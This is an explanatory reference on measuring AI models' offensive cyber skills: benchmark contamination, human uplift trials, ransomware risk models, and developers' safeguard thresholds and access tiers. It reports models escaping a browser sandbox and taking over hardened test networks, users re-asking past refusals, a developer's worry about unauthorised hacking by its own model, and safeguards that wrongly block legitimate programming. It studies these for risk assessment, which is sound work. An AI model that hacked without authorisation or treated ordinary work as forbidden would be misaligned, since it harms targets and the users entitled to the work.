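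CVE dates are an imprecise guide to what a model saw in training. Developers often publish a patch before the CVE record appears, so a model may have seen the patch for a CVE dated a week after the model's cutoff. A low score on recent flaws also doesn't prove that earlier tests were contaminated. Models did very badly on the recent flaws in the VentiVul test, but the test's restrictive set-up may explain that.

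### Does contamination differ by class?

None of these studies reports the effect of the cutoff separately for each vulnerability class. OpenAI's two tests cover a single program, and KEX-bench consists mostly of memory errors. JavaVulBench has the date and CWE label needed for this breakdown for every CVE, but Szolnoki and Antal report results by date only for all classes combined.

Common vulnerability classes may be no more contaminated than rare ones. Contamination depends on whether a model has seen the particular flaws in the test, and any test case based on a CVE has at least one public record, however rare its class. Models have probably read about far more cases of cross-site scripting, which ranks first in MITRE's Top 25, than of most other weaknesses. But reading thousands of examples teaches a model to recognize cross-site scripting, a skill it can use on new code.

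The amount of published material about each flaw may matter more than the number of flaws in the class. A memory error in Chrome may have a long technical write-up and a published exploit, while a cross-site scripting flaw in an obscure plug-in may have only a two-sentence advisory. If so, test cases for memory errors would be more contaminated on average, even though cross-site scripting has more CVEs.

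Some indirect evidence suggests that public records help models more with some kinds of flaw than others. In PentestEval, models listed 45% of all the weaknesses on average but only 17% of those without a CVE. The paper's examples of weaknesses without a CVE are weak credentials, faulty configuration and badly managed privileges, which many studies would class as access control. But the models were using web search, so the gap shows the value of finding a public record during an attack, not of having read it in training.

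Uneven contamination could seriously distort a class profile. Suppose a model can find 40% of unfamiliar flaws in two classes. It also remembers half of the test's memory errors and a tenth of its access control flaws, and finds every flaw it remembers. Its scores would be:

memory errors = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

access control = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%

These invented scores differ by 24 percentage points, although the model is equally skilled at both classes. Contamination could also hide a real difference in skill.

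### Why clean cases run out

Measuring contamination by class requires enough flaws of each class from after a model's cutoff, and there are very few. Of the 40 CVEs in KEX-bench, only three came out after any model's published cutoff. All three came after the cutoffs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, but only one came after the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Jang and colleagues therefore decline to calculate a success rate for the period after the cutoff. The three CVEs yield 16 results in each setting because several agents and models attempted the same flaws. Of those 16 results, 13 are for Windows, where agents did much worse, so a comparison with the older CVEs would mostly show the difference between Windows and Linux.

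Even a large dataset has few cases per vulnerability class once those from before a model's training cutoff are removed. In JavaVulBench, 4,945 of the 12,139 methods in the test set are from after Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. If 17% of them are vulnerable, as in the whole collection, that leaves about 850 vulnerable methods. The collection has roughly three vulnerable methods per CVE, so these would come from about 280 CVEs. It has 225 CWE categories, so the average category would have little more than one post-cutoff CVE, and many would have none. The collection ends in 2025, so it has no post-cutoff cases for a model with a 2026 cutoff.

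Dividing OpenAI's 20 recent vulnerabilities by class would produce samples just as small. Four equal classes would have five cases each, and a score of two out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 77%.

Each new model makes the problem worse, because its training data may include CVEs that were published after earlier models' cutoffs. Replacing those test cases takes time, since somebody has to find and disclose a new flaw, the developer has to fix it, and a tester has to build a working copy of the vulnerable program. Enough new CVEs may appear within a few months for a common class of vulnerability, but with a rare class, the next model may be released before there are enough to test the current one.

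Researchers can reuse old flaws in ways that make memorized answers less useful. Shen and colleagues changed the code in PatchBench so that a remembered patch helps less, and KEX-bench changes its targets so that a remembered exploit helps less. Neither method removes what a model has learned about the cause of the flaw.

Korda and Evron instead judge their system by the previously unknown vulnerabilities it finds in current software. A model can't have read an advisory for a flaw that nobody has reported. But counting the vulnerabilities a system finds can't produce a recall score for any class.

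## How do estimates of uplift use capability scores, and do they separate classes?

Even an uncontaminated score doesn't measure how much a model would help an attacker, because attackers already have fuzzers, published exploits and their own skill. Suppose a gang breaks into 10 of every 100 shops it attacks with its usual tools, and 15 of every 100 with a model's help. The model's uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, whatever it scores on a benchmark. Researchers have estimated uplift with trials involving people and with mathematical models of attacks. None of the main published estimates takes into account how a model's skill differs between classes of vulnerability.

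An uplift estimate depends on what the model is compared with. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* against comparing each new model only with earlier AI systems, because each step may look small while the total risk keeps growing.

### Trials with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trial compared their results with those of participants who worked without AI. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. The tasks covered network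 operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Most of the differences between the groups were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

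An 18-point gap can easily be insignificant in a trial of this size. Suppose half the participants were novices, which would put about 39 in each group, and about 30% of them finished. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.20

The margin is 20 percentage points. If the researchers had divided the novices further, with different people working on each of four vulnerability classes, each group would have had about ten people and the margin would have been about 40 points.

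Safeguards probably lowered the uplift too. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. An attacker using a model without safeguards wouldn't lose that time.

The results also went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the people in the trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

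This retest had no control group, so it measured what the agents could do largely by themselves. But the trial had already shown that people rarely completed the harder chains without AI, so the uplift on those chains must be large for anyone who can install Claude Code. The uplift may be smaller against real targets, because the challenges had no defenders. One model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target system.

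A hacking contest in November 2025 provides weaker evidence from many more people. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. Teams registered as one kind or the other, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled or more committed, although the organiser, Hack The Box, calls the comparison controlled. The 36 challenges covered nine security domains, which don't correspond to vulnerability classes.

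*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people repair vulnerable code, uses a design that could separate classes more efficiently. Each participant patches two flaws by hand and two with a model's help, with up to 30 minutes for each. Participants can search the web in both conditions, so the comparison shows what the model adds to ordinary tools. Hidden tests then check for patches that pass the visible tests without fixing the flaw. Because people patch every flaw both ways across the study, researchers can compare the model's help from one flaw to the next. They would still need several flaws of each class to tell whether class or ordinary difficulty explained a difference.

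### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

Trials are expensive, and their results apply to particular models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates uplift from benchmark scores, which evaluators can update cheaply. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack, including a ransomware attack on a small business in which criminals copy the firm's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

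The researchers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. The researchers keep a few of the 560 possible combinations, choosing ones that are realistic, were mostly common in the past, and are likely to change with AI. They describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They estimate the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, all of which must succeed. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

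Next comes a baseline, which is the risk without useful help from AI. The researchers base it on past incidents and published statistics, and a security expert reviews it. In the ransomware scenario, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year. Nine steps can fail, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million:

chance of success = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

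expected loss = 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The data behind these numbers are thin, partly because attackers publish little and rarely mention failures. To test the expert review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer.

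To account for AI, the researchers chose a benchmark as an indicator for each quantity they re-estimated. They wanted benchmarks that other researchers accept, that no model had yet mastered, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. They considered several, including PrimeVul and CyberGym, and chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.

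Experts then judge what a given score would mean for an attack. For example, they estimate how likely a gang is to break into a small firm's network if a certain task is the hardest its model can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. In the ransomware scenario, each expert re-estimates ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 estimates.

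The last step is a simulation in which a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values as in the baseline calculation. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

### What the ransomware estimate shows

The table gives the most likely value for each step that can fail. "Current" means the best benchmark scores in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an agent using o3 solved 12.5% of BountyBench. "Saturated" means AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

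| Step | Benchmark | Baseline | Current | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (breaking in) | BountyBench | 60% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| Execution (running the gang's code) | BountyBench | 50% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights) | BountyBench | 70% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | None | 85% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | Cybench | 65% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
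| Collection (gathering data) | None | 90% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| Command and control (directing the malware) | None | 90% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | None | 85% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Impact (encrypting data and blocking recovery) | Cybench | 80% | 82.5% | 84.1% |

The estimate multiplies the steps together, so improving any one raises the result. If initial access rose from 60% to 76.5% and nothing else changed, the expected loss would rise by 28%, from $102 million to about $130 million.

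Discovery hardly changes between the last two columns, going from 0.8111 to 0.8106. In ATT&CK, discovery means finding servers, shared folders and backups after breaking in, not finding vulnerabilities, so the flat result isn't evidence that better models would find no more flaws. The researchers gave this step a baseline of 85%, and to save effort they didn't re-estimate any step with a baseline of 85% or more, so no benchmark affects its estimate. The difference is therefore probably noise from the simulation, and collection, which also has no benchmark, changes by more. The fall from the 85% baseline probably comes from how the researchers fitted a distribution to the baseline range, since nobody judged that AI would make this step harder.

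To produce the re-estimated figures in the table, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Nine human experts also worked through the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total losses, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

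Some of the simulated results are also hard to believe. The chance of execution falls slightly from the current column to the saturated column, although the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appears to reduce total risk below the baseline. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder an attacker, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

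For ransomware, the most likely annual loss is $103 million with current AI and $196 million with AI that saturates the benchmarks. The 90% ranges largely overlap, at $9 million to $1.7 billion and $30 million to $2.9 billion. The baseline figure of $102 million was calculated by multiplying central values, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their closeness doesn't show that current AI adds almost nothing. Murray and colleagues present their numbers as a starting point for criticism and advise against using the exact values for decisions.

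A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method, doubts that benchmark scores are the right starting point. The commenter would instead describe a model's known abilities to security experts and ask them how much damage to expect. The experts could then use richer evidence, which could include how the model's skill differs between classes of vulnerability. But they would have to repeat the exercise for every model, whereas a mapping from benchmark scores can be reused.

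### A network that accepts more kinds of evidence

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a broader approach using Bayesian networks, which represent a risk as variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. When new evidence changes one probability, the computer updates the rest. The ransomware calculation is a simple network of this kind.

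Jackson and colleagues would feed their network benchmark scores, attempts by testers to elicit harmful behaviour, reports on what attackers are doing, historical data and expert opinion. They also suggest studying uplift among people at different skill levels.

These sources can disagree, so the network needs a way to weigh them. One option is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with more for a confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of attacks succeed, and the researchers count this as three successes in ten imaginary attacks. If 20 of 40 real attacks then succeed, the updated estimate is:

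(3 + 20) ÷ (10 + 40) = 46%

The expert's opinion matters less as real data accumulate, but such data are scarce for AI-enabled attacks. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for security products.

The worked example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other information. Its variables include how realistic and well personalised the messages are, and how much of the work AI automates. The example shows how to choose and connect the variables but doesn't produce a finished estimate of risk.

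### Where class drops out

Neither the ransomware model nor the phishing example has an input for vulnerability class. This matters little for phishing, where the attacker mainly exploits people's trust, but more for ransomware, where the gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software.

Murray and colleagues began with a list of attack types that included SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but replaced it because most of its entries describe only part of an attack. In the final ransomware scenario, every flaw that could let the gang in falls under "public-facing app exploit".

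The same BountyBench score informs the estimates for both initial access and privilege escalation. A gang might break in through an injection flaw in a web application, then use a memory error in the operating system to gain administrator rights. A model that is good at exploiting only one of these classes would help with only one of the steps, and a single score can't show which one.

Ranking tasks by difficulty also hides class differences, because experts assume that a model that can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. A model whose skill varies by class might solve a hard memory task but fail an easy access-control task. Difficulty rankings can fail in practice, as in Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, where GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

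One of the method's rules is to divide a step when evaluators would measure AI's ability at its parts differently, which could justify dividing initial access by class. But Murray and colleagues note that experts who estimate narrow parts may each imagine a different attack, so their answers may not fit together. Dividing initial access into four classes would also raise the number of quantities to estimate from ten to 13, and the number of estimates each expert makes from 50 to 65. Even if BountyBench's 40 vulnerabilities were spread evenly across the four classes, each would have only ten.

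A class profile would also have to be measured on the right task. The gangs in this scenario buy exploit code for known vulnerabilities, so a model's skill at turning a published flaw into a working exploit would affect the estimate much more than its skill at finding zero-days, which would barely matter.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It lists how finely to divide a risk model as an unresolved problem, and reports that the field has no consensus on the best current methods.

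### Which flaws attackers use

An estimate that separated classes would need a weight for each one. The number of CVEs in a class is a poor guide to that weight, because attackers have reliable exploits for only a small share of them. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Qualys showing that in 2023 more than 7,000 vulnerabilities had proof-of-concept code, but only 206 (0.77% of all vulnerabilities disclosed that year) had exploit code ready for use in attacks.

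The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a more direct record, a catalogue of CVEs that attackers are known to have exploited. Sorting its entries by CWE label would show how many exploited flaws fall into each class. But the catalogue lists each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one victim or thousands, and the counts would be only as reliable as the labels. Neither risk-modelling team uses the catalogue to weight scores by class.

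Jackson and colleagues think that developers pay too much attention to novel threats and may overlook gradual changes in common ones. Murray and colleagues also favour studying scenarios that have been common in the past. The same reasoning would support giving more weight to vulnerability classes that attackers already exploit.

Murray and colleagues concede that this approach favours familiar attacks, but they think that is reasonable for a 12-month forecast. The bias could be more serious for vulnerability classes, because past attacks partly reflect which exploits people could obtain. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers even to exploit known flaws, whereas Claude Code can now write and run it on demand. If models turn many of the thousands of proofs of concept into working exploits, attackers may start using classes of flaw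 they previously ignored. Weights based on past attacks would then be too low for the classes where AI had provided the most uplift.

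## Do safeguard thresholds distinguish between vulnerability classes?

The thresholds at which AI developers promise stronger cyber safeguards don't distinguish between vulnerability classes either. OpenAI defines its thresholds mainly by targets and severity, and Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it still restricts its models' hacking skills.

### Three companies, three approaches

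OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one cyber level. The table paraphrases wording from both companies' policies, as collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

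| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
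| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |

A hardened system is one with extra protections that make it more difficult to break into.

Anthropic came closest to a cyber threshold in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. That version listed sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but Anthropic had not decided on a threshold or safeguards. Anthropic dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.

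The February rewrite also changed what a threshold does. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied each capability level to required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace.

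Anthropic can still hold a model back over cyber risk. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests, weren't good enough yet. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company was concerned about both criminals and unauthorised hacking by the model itself. Outsiders can't check this decision against a cyber threshold, because Anthropic hasn't published one.

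### Severity and target are different from class

The first condition for OpenAI's Critical level covers every severity level and many systems, but it includes no requirement about the type of mistake behind a flaw.

Severity describes how much damage a flaw could do. The badge program's missing length check has low severity if an attacker can only use it to stop the printer. The same mistake in a hospital's server might let an attacker take control of the server, which would make it critical. A model could therefore develop exploits at every severity level using only memory safety flaws.

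Requiring a model to exploit many targets would guarantee a variety of vulnerability classes only if different targets had different kinds of flaw. Operating systems and browsers both contain a great deal of C and C++ code, so a model that could exploit only memory errors might still break into many of them. Model A, the invented example from the start of this reference, was strong on memory safety and weak on logic bugs. It might meet the many-target requirement if it could exploit the flaws it found.

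The invented model B had the opposite strengths and might not meet the same condition. It could still reach Critical under the second condition by taking over a well-protected company through badly set permissions, because that condition covers whole attacks and doesn't require any particular number of vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a number for "many" or a test for "hardened". Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an estimate of harm instead. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Vulnerability class could affect the harm estimate indirectly, because a model might add more harm by finding logic bugs than by finding memory errors that fuzzers already catch.

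### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it had settled on a rating for Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and it released Astra two days later.

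#### OpenAI's browser and operating system tests

The most direct evidence comes from two tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the experts could step in for safety and check the results, but couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. It could search the web and use up to 64 helper agents.

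The first target was a browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to confine a web page's code. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

The second target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities and gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI's accounts of this test differ slightly. The announcement describes several vulnerabilities combined into a chain, while the system card describes a complete exploit that used one of them.

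The difference matters for a class profile because a chain might combine flaws of different classes. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the class of any flaw in either test. It withholds the products' names, their configurations and how the exploits work because some systems may not have a fix yet. That is a good reason to withhold details, but a broad label such as "memory error" would reveal much less. Irregular used such labels for two unpatched flaws it had found.

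#### OpenAI's automated tests

Most of the automated evidence comes from tests on programs in which memory errors are common. ExploitBench and its newer version contain 61 flaws from Chrome's V8 engine. SEC-bench Pro has 183 from V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym has 869 from V8, the Linux kernel and other C and C++ programs. The total is 1,113 cases, although some flaws may appear in more than one test. These cases are useful for measuring skill at memory errors but provide very little evidence about skill at access control in a web shop.

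OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI groups the results by the type of component:

| Component | Astra's successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which run other programs' code | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| Parsers, which read files in a given format | 5 of 14 | 16% to 61% |
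| Proxies, which control outgoing network traffic | 1 of 3 | 6% to 79% |

The intervals overlap, so these results don't show that Astra is better at attacking one type of component than another. They also don't show how its skill varies by vulnerability class, because one type of component, such as a parser, can have a memory error or a logic bug.

#### Irregular's fully hardened targets

Irregular, an outside tester, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in the FrontierCyber tests, a limit that OpenAI's experts did not find. Astra also failed all seven challenges at the highest difficulty level, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 35%.

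The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable. The models in Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI let Astra search the web and work on the browser for 41 hours in total. Neither company has published its criteria for calling a target hardened, so they may have used the word differently. Irregular's result is a reason to doubt that Astra can reliably break into "many" hardened systems, but it doesn't disprove the Critical rating.

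Irregular classifies three flaws in its case studies, two as memory errors and one as an access control flaw. One of the memory errors was found in a browser with the content sandbox turned off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI mentions another flaw Irregular found, which let an attacker read and change data in a cloud database without logging in. Several kinds of mistake could allow this, so the description doesn't identify the flaw's class.

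#### The UK institute's network

Stronger support for the rating came in December 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulates a small company network with weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

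Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

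The models also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 76% on this network, but other networks could be harder.

The result is more convincing because no route was planted and the models had to find their own way in. That also means success doesn't show which classes of vulnerability a model can exploit, since an attack on a whole network can combine stolen passwords, loose permissions and several software flaws.

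### Restrictions by activity and by user

The published restrictions on these models depend on what users want to do and who they are. For Astra, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model with a monitoring system. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checks whether a response falls into a forbidden category. For users without special approval, OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits.

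Security professionals can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often Astra completed four kinds of work.

| Work | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities | Below 100% | 100% |
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, or simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| A wider set of advanced cyber requests | – | 3.5% |

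These figures show what the safeguards allow. The 2.4% for exploits under standard safeguards doesn't measure Astra's skill, because Astra completed 92% of the same kind of work with Daybreak Blue. The 3.5% in the last row shows that approved users still face limits. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky and limits access from some countries.

OpenAI does not publish completion rates by vulnerability class. Its published examples of forbidden categories are all activities, but it keeps parts of its safeguards report private, so other categories could depend on vulnerability class.

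Restricting an activity may still affect some classes more than others. Turning a memory error into a working exploit can take days of extra work, so blocking exploit development removes much of the model's help. With some access control flaws, finding the flaw is nearly the whole attack. Someone who discovers that a shop shows customers each other's invoices has already seen an invoice they shouldn't have. A rule that allowed discovery but blocked exploitation would therefore protect less against this kind of flaw. OpenAI hasn't published results showing how large this difference is.

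Anthropic blocks more cyber work for ordinary users. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, have safeguards that block most cyber work. Anthropic acknowledges that these safeguards can also stop legitimate programming, and says it is trying to reduce such errors.

Security teams that pass Anthropic's checks can apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) names them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude* (Antipov, 2026) reports that users at the highest level can work on power grids, banks and flight control systems. The top level therefore depends partly on the target, but a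 power grid's software can contain flaws of any class.

Restricting access by class would be difficult in any case, because a user who asks a model to search a program for flaws doesn't know which kind it will find. The developer could check the class only after the model had found a flaw, and by then the user might already know about it.

### Critics and a proposal for common thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic criticism, and it covers much more than cyber risk. It scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

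These critics conclude that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept a promise. OpenAI's "many" has the same weakness, since two honest evaluators could disagree about whether one browser and one operating system count as "many". The scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not how well the company behaves, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Murray also co-wrote the ransomware risk model, so at least one of the critics has an interest in numerical methods.

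Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism by saying that nobody can yet specify the right tests far in advance. It therefore asks developers to make a strong case that their systems are safe, but concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good case. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but object that this discretion leaves outsiders with little to check.

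The blog ai.rud.is (2026) complains more narrowly that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has no separate chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks, even though the blog considers them the biggest reason for changes throughout the report. Without a rating, readers can't easily compare Anthropic's view of cyber risk from one report to the next.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum threshold that any company could make stricter. They would express it as expected harm, calculated for each possible attack route by the same kind of multiplication as in the ransomware model.

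The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The total harm is $100 million. If AI raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 6%, the total would be $180 million, so the harm due to AI would be $80 million. The researchers then adjust this estimate for how the company releases the model. Limiting access to approved users lowers it, and publishing the model's weights, which anyone would need to run a copy, can raise it.

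A common unit would let auditors compare thresholds that companies have worded differently. The researchers think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold are similar enough to compare this way, but no other company has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. They take their estimate of the total harm from cybercrime from Lukosiute and colleagues (2026), who put it at about $500 billion a year, and treat it only as a rough guide. The estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a spread of $900 billion, while California's AI safety law uses $1 billion in damage to help define a catastrophic risk. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative, and the effect of restricting access is among the least certain.

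The proposal doesn't separate vulnerability classes either. Its formula for the chance of breaking into a network combines one probability for phishing with one for exploiting a vulnerability. An auditor could split the second probability by class, but would need evidence on each class that the companies don't publish.

### Is one strong class enough?

None of the three companies has published a rule for a model that excels at one class of vulnerability and does badly at the others. However, their policies and the proposal for common thresholds contain relevant arguments.

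One argument for acting on a single strong class is that an attacker may need only one way in. Anterola and colleagues use this logic when an attacker can choose between phishing and a software flaw. Applied to classes, it makes a specialist about as dangerous as a generalist. Suppose one invented model has a 60% chance of breaking into a company through a memory error and no chance through any other class. Another has a 20% chance through each of four classes, and the chances are independent:

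specialist = 60%

generalist = 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁴ ≈ 59%

OpenAI's disaster scenarios support the same conclusion. One is an exploit against a widely used system that is "wormable", meaning it could spread by itself from computer to computer. A single flaw of any class might be enough for that. Stelling and colleagues call for safety margins, which also supports acting early, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

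The case for requiring breadth is that an attacker may have to complete every step of an attack, as in the ransomware model. If one step required a memory error and the next an access control flaw, the specialist's chance of completing both would be 60% × 0 = 0, and the generalist's would be 20% × 20% = 4%. OpenAI's first route to Critical also requires breadth, because it specifies "many" systems, but this is breadth across targets, not vulnerability classes.

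Requiring skill across vulnerability classes before restrictions apply would also spare defenders some inconvenience. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at launch. If strong skill in one class triggered the same restrictions, a model that was good only at memory errors could become less useful to the people trying to fix them.

Supporters of an early trigger can reply that attackers don't have to rely on one model. They can buy an exploit, steal a password or use a second model for a step the first can't do. Developers can also reduce the burden on defenders by restricting particular activities instead of the whole model, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue. But this helps only people who apply and pass the checks, and a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may do neither.

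Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model adds severe harm, not on how many vulnerability classes it is good at. Strength in one class would be enough if it added such harm, but moderate skill in every class would not be enough if attackers could already do the same things without AI. Applying the threshold to a model that is strong in only some classes would require an estimate of the harm from each class, which none of the main published risk models provides.
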